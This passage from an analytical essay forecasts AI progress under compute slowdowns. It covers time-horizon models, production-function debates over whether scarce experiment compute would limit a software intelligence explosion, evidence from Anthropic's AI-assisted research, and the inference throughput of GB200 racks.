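This supports the view that growth will slow around 2028, but not Nesov's estimate of how much. A developer that could no longer increase its share would still grow with the industry. If its growth fell from fourfold to 2.6-fold a year, effective compute from hardware would grow at 69 percent of its old rate on a logarithmic scale, compared with about a quarter in Nesov's case. Epoch AI likewise expects no "wall" in 2029, but calculates that continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more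 than double its yearly spending, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 because of safety concerns, although the chips they needed were available. Comparisons of model release dates with compute trends should exclude the time lost to these pauses, because otherwise the delays would look like the result of a chip shortage.

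### From compute to time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a rule for converting slower compute growth into a delay in AI capabilities. They conclude that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon of AI systems also grows half as fast.

They start by assuming that the horizon depends on effective training compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

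Here *Y* is the 50 percent time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better methods. Researchers improve the methods by running experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *E* is experiment compute. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means that new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>*β*</sup>. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

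growth rate of *A* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × growth rate of *E*

with both rates on a logarithmic scale. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the rates for *A* and *C*. If *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1 percent, and training and experiment compute both grow at rate *g*, then

growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ* ÷ *β*) × *g*

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. In this model, that requires *γ* to have been constant, which means that the horizon is a power of effective compute. The coefficient of *g* is then constant, so halving *g* halves the horizon's growth rate.

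Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454, so ten times more training compute with the same methods makes the horizon about 2.8 (10<sup>0.454</sup>) times as long. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *λ* ÷ *β* at OpenAI. With these values, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to METR's original seven-month trend.

That agreement doesn't show that compute caused the trend. Staff, spending and training data also grew during those years, and any of them could form a fairly straight line when plotted against the horizon. The causal claim comes from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input that limits the development of better methods. That assumption also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips.

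Accounting for human researchers changes the result only slightly. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The model also leaves out any delay between a change in compute and its effect on released models. Someone replying to Nesov guesses that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more efficiently. If so, a slowdown in compute growth in 2029 would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032, and capabilities due before then would arrive nearly on time.

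### The Llama and Qwen test

The model implies that, with methods held fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that the slope should be the same for different methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods at several sizes.

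They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared-slope *R*<sup>2</sup>, which would be 1 if each group's points lay exactly on a line with the same slope, was 0.906.

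The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that a run with an efficient balance of model size and data would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised the *R*<sup>2</sup> to 0.949.

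The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families. It also tests only the effect of training compute. With *λ* ÷ *β* at 0.95, nearly half of the predicted slowdown comes from slower progress in methods, and comparing models trained with the same methods can't test that part.

Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve that allows for this flattening fits slightly better, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.972, and implies longer delays because each further gain in the horizon takes more compute. With this curve, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent success rises from two years to seven. The two curves fit almost equally well but give very different delays, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact dates.

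### What a slowdown would cost in months

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending projections as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, it would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than the past trend suggests.

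The calculation is easy to repeat for other cases. A working month is about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon, the lower bound METR gives for Claude Mythos Preview, to 167 hours takes

log<sub>2</sub>(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

If the horizon doubles every four months, this increase takes about 14 months. If growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the same increase takes 27 months. At 80 percent success, Mythos Preview's horizon starts at 3.1 hours, so it needs 5.8 doublings. The table applies the proportional rule to different slowdowns, starting from fourfold yearly growth in compute.

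| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | One month at 50% success | One month at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (no slowdown) | 4 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 2.6 times (growth with the industry) | 5.8 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| 2 times (growth rate halves) | 8 months | 27 months | 46 months |
| 1.4 times (spending stops growing) | 16.5 months | 56 months | 95 months |

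The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If growth halved only after a year, the 50 percent horizon would already have completed three of the 3.4 doublings it needs to reach one month, and it would get there less than two months late. The 80 percent horizon would still need nearly three doublings and would reach one month 11 months late. Whitfill and colleagues find much longer delays for harder tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute has slowed.

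### Does the rule survive faster doubling?

The original seven-month doubling time no longer describes recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The horizon rose from about 110 minutes for o3 in spring 2025 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview a year later, which also works out to just under four months per doubling. However, METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

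Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the faster trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the successful ones. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

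Some increases in time horizon may be easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress look faster while models were in the easier range, but o3 was already past it. The finding also weakens the case for assuming a single power law, at least for shorter tasks.

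In this model, compute would have to grow about tenfold a year to explain a four-month doubling time on its own. OpenAI's total compute grew only about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a smaller share of it went to research and development in 2025. The proportional rule therefore fits the period from 2019 to 2025 better than it fits recent progress.

A METR study of Anthropic provides more direct evidence that something besides compute is now contributing to AI progress. METR reviewed the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its conclusions in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause this acceleration, and attributes about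 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

Other possible causes include hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that these might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because before publication Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The index also covers only well-defined tasks, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

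If AI assistance explains the faster trend, a compute slowdown may cost less time than the proportional rule implies. Suppose the progress behind the old seven-month doubling time depends on compute, and everything added since then does not. The horizon now doubles three times a year, of which 1.7 doublings come from the part that depends on compute. Halving compute growth removes about 0.86 of a doubling and leaves

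3 − 0.86 = 2.14 doublings a year

or one every 5.6 months. Going from 16 to 167 hours would then take 19 months. The delay is about five months, while the proportional rule gives more than a year.

That is probably too optimistic, since AI systems that help with research also run on chips and need experiments to test their ideas. METR saw no sign that compute or anything else would seriously hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion. Anthropic's compute is also still growing quickly, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

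### OpenAI's larger spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans several times since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Stan (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026) reports that the company gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in a July presentation. Hess (*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026) reports a target of $750 billion, also from July. All three targets run to 2030.

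A larger budget doesn't necessarily shorten the delay in this model, because the horizon's growth depends on how fast compute grows rather than how much there is. If OpenAI's spending were 43 percent higher in every year, the horizon would jump once, by about two months of growth at the current pace, and then grow as slowly as before.

The larger total does imply somewhat faster growth if the starting point stays the same. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the $856 billion covers 2026 through 2030 and spending grows by the same factor *r* each year, then

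50 × (1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>3</sup> + *r*<sup>4</sup>) = 856

which gives *r* ≈ 1.65. A total of $600 billion gives about 1.45. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year under the larger plan and twofold under the smaller one. The larger plan would bring a one-month horizon at 50 percent success forward by about four months.

Both plans still imply a marked slowdown after 2026, when OpenAI's spending roughly triples. The later years of its projections are weak evidence that growth will slow, because OpenAI has repeatedly raised its budget and may do so again. But it expects to earn only $840 billion over the same five years, less than the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute, which limits how much more it can spend without more revenue or new investors.

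Spending plans also don't guarantee that the capacity will be ready. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！*, a Chinese financial report by 鲍 and 张 from September 2026, notes that most of the 6 GW OpenAI had ordered from Oracle was still in development. OpenAI reportedly considered itself very short of compute at the time.

### Work that is harder to check

All these delays apply to tasks whose results a program or reviewer can check. METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also cover work that calls for judgment. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

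Time horizons may also be growing more slowly on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the length of research task AI can complete inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His comparison covers only a few months and relies mainly on one company's data, but those tasks are closer to what an employer would want done.

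A compute slowdown causes a longer delay if AI capabilities are already growing more slowly. If the time horizon on real research work doubles every eight months, halving its growth rate would delay the step from 16 to 167 hours by 27 months, twice the delay under METR's four-month doubling trend.

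## Would a shortage of compute hold back automated AI research?

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and some researchers expect them to take over the whole research process within a few years. Better methods would then produce AI systems that are better at research, and those systems would find still better methods. If this cycle kept accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, it would be what is called a software intelligence explosion. The main objection is that researchers, human or AI, must run experiments to learn which ideas work, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run.

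Existing compute could supply an enormous amount of research labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. In one test, AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models and that OpenAI would stop serving customers.

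### How far can labour go without more chips?

A production function is an equation that gives output from the amounts of each input. The version most often used in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*Y* = (*a* × *K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *a*) × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *a* is the weight on compute. All three quantities equal 1 today. The number *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is

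*σ* = 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

If *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, so *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> shrinks toward zero as labour grows. With equal weights and fixed compute, output can never exceed 0.5<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. An elasticity of 0.67 gives a *ρ* of −0.5 and a ceiling of 0.5<sup>−2</sup>, or 4, while an elasticity of 0.83 gives a *ρ* of −0.2 and a ceiling of 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
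|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, outputs in the four cases are so close that they would be hard to distinguish using ordinary data. With a million times the labour, the highest output is 250 times the lowest. Two people who disagree slightly about the elasticity can therefore make similar forecasts for the next year or two of AI research but very different ones for later years.

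The ceiling also depends on the weights, and equal weights may give labour too much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

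### When would progress speed up by itself?

Faster research isn't enough for an explosion, because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. As in the time-horizon model, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to

*Y*<sup>*λ*</sup> ÷ *A*<sup>*β*</sup>

If compute didn't matter, output would depend only on AI labour, which would grow in proportion to *A*. Progress would then accelerate whenever *λ* ÷ *β* exceeded 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated this ratio for three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend well below 1.

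Chan and colleagues use the averages of those estimates, 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, to calculate how fast an explosion could be. Each doubling of *A* would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. They deliberately leave out compute, which other models in this field also omit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, leaves experiment bottlenecks to later research.

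Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what changes when experiments need a fixed stock of chips.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *λ* ÷ *β* is greater than 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *λ* ÷ *β*, multiplied by labour's weight, is greater than 1 |
| Below 1 | *β* is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

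The middle case is harder to meet than it looks, because equal weights would cut Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to between 0.6 and 0.95, all too low for an explosion. The full cut is debatable, because they measured research effort by counting authors. But compute grew over the same years, so their figures probably count some of what the extra chips achieved as people's work.

### What AI companies' spending reveals

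Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimizes its costs, its choice of inputs should follow

ln(*K* ÷ *L*) = *σ* × ln(*w* ÷ *r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 0.67, a company would use about five times as much research compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget would fall. With an elasticity of 2, it would use 100 times as much and the share would rise.

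The share rose, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. If this estimate is right, AI labour could easily replace chips, and a compute shortage would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

But as models grow, the experiments needed to improve them may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments near the size of the largest training run instead of operations. If an operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of that size costs 100 times more. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that keeps getting more expensive probably can't replace it with something else. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour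 is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. The data can't show whether researchers need compute or experiments.

Both estimates also rely on the crude assumption that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they based the fraction on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant fraction would give the same estimates, but one that varied by company or year would not. The second equation includes training compute as a control, so the same number appears on both sides and largely cancels out, leaving little but staff numbers for prices to explain. An elasticity near zero could therefore result from the assumption rather than from how the companies work. Whitfill and Wu warn that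 this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The first estimate has a different weakness. Companies expanded their training for many reasons besides cheaper chips, but the equation attributes the expansion to prices. With data from 2020 onward, the elasticity falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Another method of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1 and would cap research output at about 300.

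Successive years at the same company aren't independent, so the 27 observations contain less information than 27 independent ones would. The wage data come partly from job advertisements, and the staff counts include people who do no research. These data aren't enough to tell whether compute and research labor are substitutes or complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

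### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Before anyone had estimates from AI companies, Epoch AI used an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. It argued that at this value a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Tom Davidson responded in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note that he describes as rough.

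Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. He says economists' estimates imply ceilings on the speed-up of between 2 and 100 times, but they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital looks closer to 1, perhaps because companies redesign their work around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks.

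These are good reasons to distrust the 0.7 figure, but most of them don't show that the true value is higher. Epoch AI offered manufacturing only as an example, because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. A manufacturer that reorganizes over a decade can also buy different machines, while AI researchers in this scenario would have to work with the chips they already had.

Davidson also argues that low ceilings are implausible in themselves. He doubts that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, since they could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and make every program more efficient. His argument rests mainly on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a skeptic could simply believe in a low ceiling.

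The history of AI companies gives some evidence that research labour and compute can substitute for each other. Their compute has grown far faster than their staff since AlexNet. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck and extra chips should be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. Skeptics can answer that the number of near-frontier experiments has hardly grown, because each one now takes so much more compute. The argument is therefore strong against a low elasticity between labour and raw compute, but much weaker against a low elasticity between labour and experiments.

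### Could smaller experiments be enough?

Davidson also points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research output doubles whatever the elasticity is. The condition for an explosion is then that *λ* ÷ *β* is greater than 1, the same as it would be without a compute constraint.

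Skeptics answer that more efficient methods also improve the largest model a laboratory can train. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow with the largest run, but that nobody knows whether they must.

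Davidson again replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, since progress hasn't slowed as near-frontier experiments have become rarer worldwide. But each leading company may still run as many near-frontier experiments as before. A company that raises spending on its largest training run from $1 million to $100 million can also spend 100 times more on experiments, so it can still run the same number at a thousandth of the size of its largest run.

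To escape the limit in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Learning from experiments a thousandth of the full size lets a laboratory run 1,000 times as many of them, but if that fraction never changes, the condition for an intelligence explosion doesn't change either. If the best model's effective compute rose a hundredfold, for example, the researchers would have to go from learning from experiments a thousandth of its size to learning from experiments a hundred-thousandth of its size.

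Even a cheap discovery may be of little use without more chips, because some methods pay off only in larger training runs.

### What better researchers could add

Economic estimates of the elasticity count workers but ignore how good they are. This is a serious omission because automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

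Eight guesses are weak evidence for the number, but there are signs that AI is getting better at choosing what to do next. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models.

Choosing experiments better can save only the compute that researchers now waste. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, running only those experiments would make the same chips at most ten times as productive. Further gains would have to come from better ideas, which get harder to find.

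Davidson argues that AI researchers would need only one approach that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as improving the software around a model. Cunningham and colleagues explain why such an approach might give only a temporary spurt. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If AI eliminated the compute needed for one stage, training would be only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other stage.

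### Would the limit matter only later?

Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would hardly slow an explosion early on, as the column for ten times the labour shows. He thinks the shortage would make a large difference only when AI supplied about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do.

How long the early part lasts depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose unlimited labour raises research output to its ceiling at once. Progress is back at today's speed when

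*A* = ceiling<sup>*λ*/*β*</sup>

With the averages that Chan and colleagues use, the exponent is about 1.39.

| Elasticity | Ceiling | Software gain by the time progress is back at today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 4 | 7 times |
| 0.70 | 5 | 9 times |
| 0.83 | 32 | 120 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 15,000 times |

The second row may explain Epoch AI's claim that an explosion would fizzle out before a tenfold gain, a claim Davidson says he could not fully reconstruct. The third row supports his view that an explosion could produce a large burst of progress before it fizzles out. A 120-fold gain from software alone equals about four years of progress at threefold a year.

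But Davidson defines an explosion much more strictly, as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. On the same assumptions, this would require an elasticity above 0.92. He gives such an explosion a 10 to 40 percent chance. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a less strict threshold and estimates about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

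Training time could also limit automated AI research before a shortage of chips does. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If each generation of automated researchers needed a new run, there could be only about four generations a year, although laboratories can also improve a model after its main training.

### How companies divide their research compute

Companies spend most of their research and development compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs, so they clearly find that work valuable. But spending shares show the effect of adding a little more compute or labour, not what would happen if labour grew a millionfold and compute stayed the same.

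AI systems that do research also need some of the same chips to run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, the share must have started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share itself at any company.

If running AI researchers takes up a large share of chips, fewer will be left for experiments. With constant returns, the ceiling on research output is proportional to experiment compute. A laboratory that moved half of its experiment chips to running AI researchers would halve its ceiling, from 32 to 16 at an elasticity of 0.83, so the extra labour would be worthwhile only up to a point.

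### How strong is the feedback so far?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI is already improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning growth in software efficiency divided by growth in research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from each extra point of AI capability
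- the points of capability gained for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency.

The first factor, how much methods improve as research inputs grow, is estimated at about 1, because both have grown roughly threefold a year. The third, how much capability rises as methods improve, is estimated at about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

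Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. This works out to

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the real feedback weaker still.

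The threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. If so, and if research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would be enough. But if AI only doubles productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is 4.4 percent per point, which is below the threshold in either case.

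An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the last four points alone had doubled productivity, each would have raised it by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Such acceleration could still stop once experiments become scarce, because extra capability would then add less to research.

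### Does Anthropic's record settle the question?

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't by itself determine how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the remaining work, or smaller if that work consisted mainly of waiting for experiments.

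METR's finding that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is a more direct measure of pace. It can be compared with the production function by taking the staff's fourfold productivity gain at face value. If compute is treated as fixed, although Anthropic's was growing, four times the labour with equal weights gives

- 1.8 times the output at an elasticity of 0.67
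- 1.9 times at 0.83
- 2 times at 1
- 2.3 times at Whitfill and Wu's 2.58.

All four are within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The acceleration is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour achieves nothing without extra chips, but it is equally compatible with a ceiling of 4 and with no ceiling.

### What would a direct test look like?

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are unreliable and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could randomly give its teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

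The survey would be a poor guide to the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 37 percent at an elasticity of 0.67, 40 percent at 0.83 and 41 percent at 1, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The answers could help establish the weights, but distinguishing between the elasticities requires a much larger change in labour.

AI labour would make it possible to give one group of teams 1,000 times as much labour as another, with the same experiment compute. Under the production function, the first group would progress about four times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.67, ten times as fast if it is 0.83, and 32 times as fast if it is 1. A disappointing result could mean that compute was the limit, or that the AI researchers had duplicated each other's work. To distinguish between these explanations,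 some teams would need both the extra labour and extra compute. If they did much better than the teams with only extra labour, compute would be the more likely limit.

It would take a separate trial to find out whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Teams could choose improvements using only small experiments, and the company could then test their choices in a much larger training run. The company would repeat this as its best models improved, recording the smallest experiment size that still let teams pick the right methods. If that size stayed the same, more efficient software would let the company run more and more useful experiments on its existing chips. If it grew in step with the largest run, the number of useful experiments would stay fixed until the company got more chips.

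## Is there enough hardware to run capable AI systems at scale?

Copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, but an AI model occupies chips the whole time it is in use. At 35 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes about 29 seconds. An agent that writes at that speed for eight hours needs its share of the chips for about 1,000 times as long. A capable and reliable system can therefore fail the five-part readiness test solely because there are too few chips to run it at the volume needed.

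*Agentic inference*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that an agent's session alternates between sending requests to the model, running tools and waiting. According to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), today's agents spend most of their time waiting for a person's next command. Agents that need fewer instructions will wait less, so each user will take up more hardware. An agent can also start several sub-agents that work at the same time.

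### How much can one rack write?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. The hardware is Nvidia's GB200 rack, whose 72 chips can together do 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second at 4-bit precision and read 576 terabytes (TB) per second from memory. A typical request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

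Each stage of the work takes as long as the slower of two processes:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Arithmetic limits how fast the rack can read prompts. It processes all 8,000 tokens together, so it has to load the model's parameters only once. At two operations per parameter in use, a prompt takes

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ≈ 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations

or 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's peak speed. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones, brings this to about 1 millisecond per user. Moving the data takes about 0.9 milliseconds for all the users together.

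Memory limits how fast the rack can write answers. The model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before, and the chips have to read all the parameters again for each one. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that is 500 gigabytes (GB):

500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds per token

A 1,000-token answer therefore takes at least 868 milliseconds, but the chips can serve many users each time they read the parameters. They also have to read each user's cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far. This adds about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer.

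A rack can read new prompts while other users' answers are waiting for memory. The totals for *B* simultaneous users, in milliseconds, are then

arithmetic = 1.5 × *B*

moving data = 869 + 0.5 × *B*

and the two are equal at 869 users.

| Users | Arithmetic | Moving data | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
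| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Up to 869 users, each new user adds to the total output because the hardware is already reading the parameters for the others. Beyond that, new users slow the others down without increasing the total output.

Providers can also have a small, fast model predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. Each correct prediction saves the large model from having to read its parameters again. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 when memory is the limit, but it doesn't help when a rack is already using all its arithmetic capacity.

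Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that chips reach about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduce the estimated output of one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second, which is enough to serve about 11,000 people at once at 35 tokens per second each.

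The largest of those tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the corrected figure is still an extrapolation. NVIDIA's table of benchmark results, *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, gives it some support. A GB200 rack produced 486,000 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, a model of similar design, although the requests had different lengths. The same rack produced only 15,000 with Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters than DeepSeek R1 but uses all of them for every token. That test also used long documents, so the model's design explains only part of the difference.

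### Why long contexts reduce capacity

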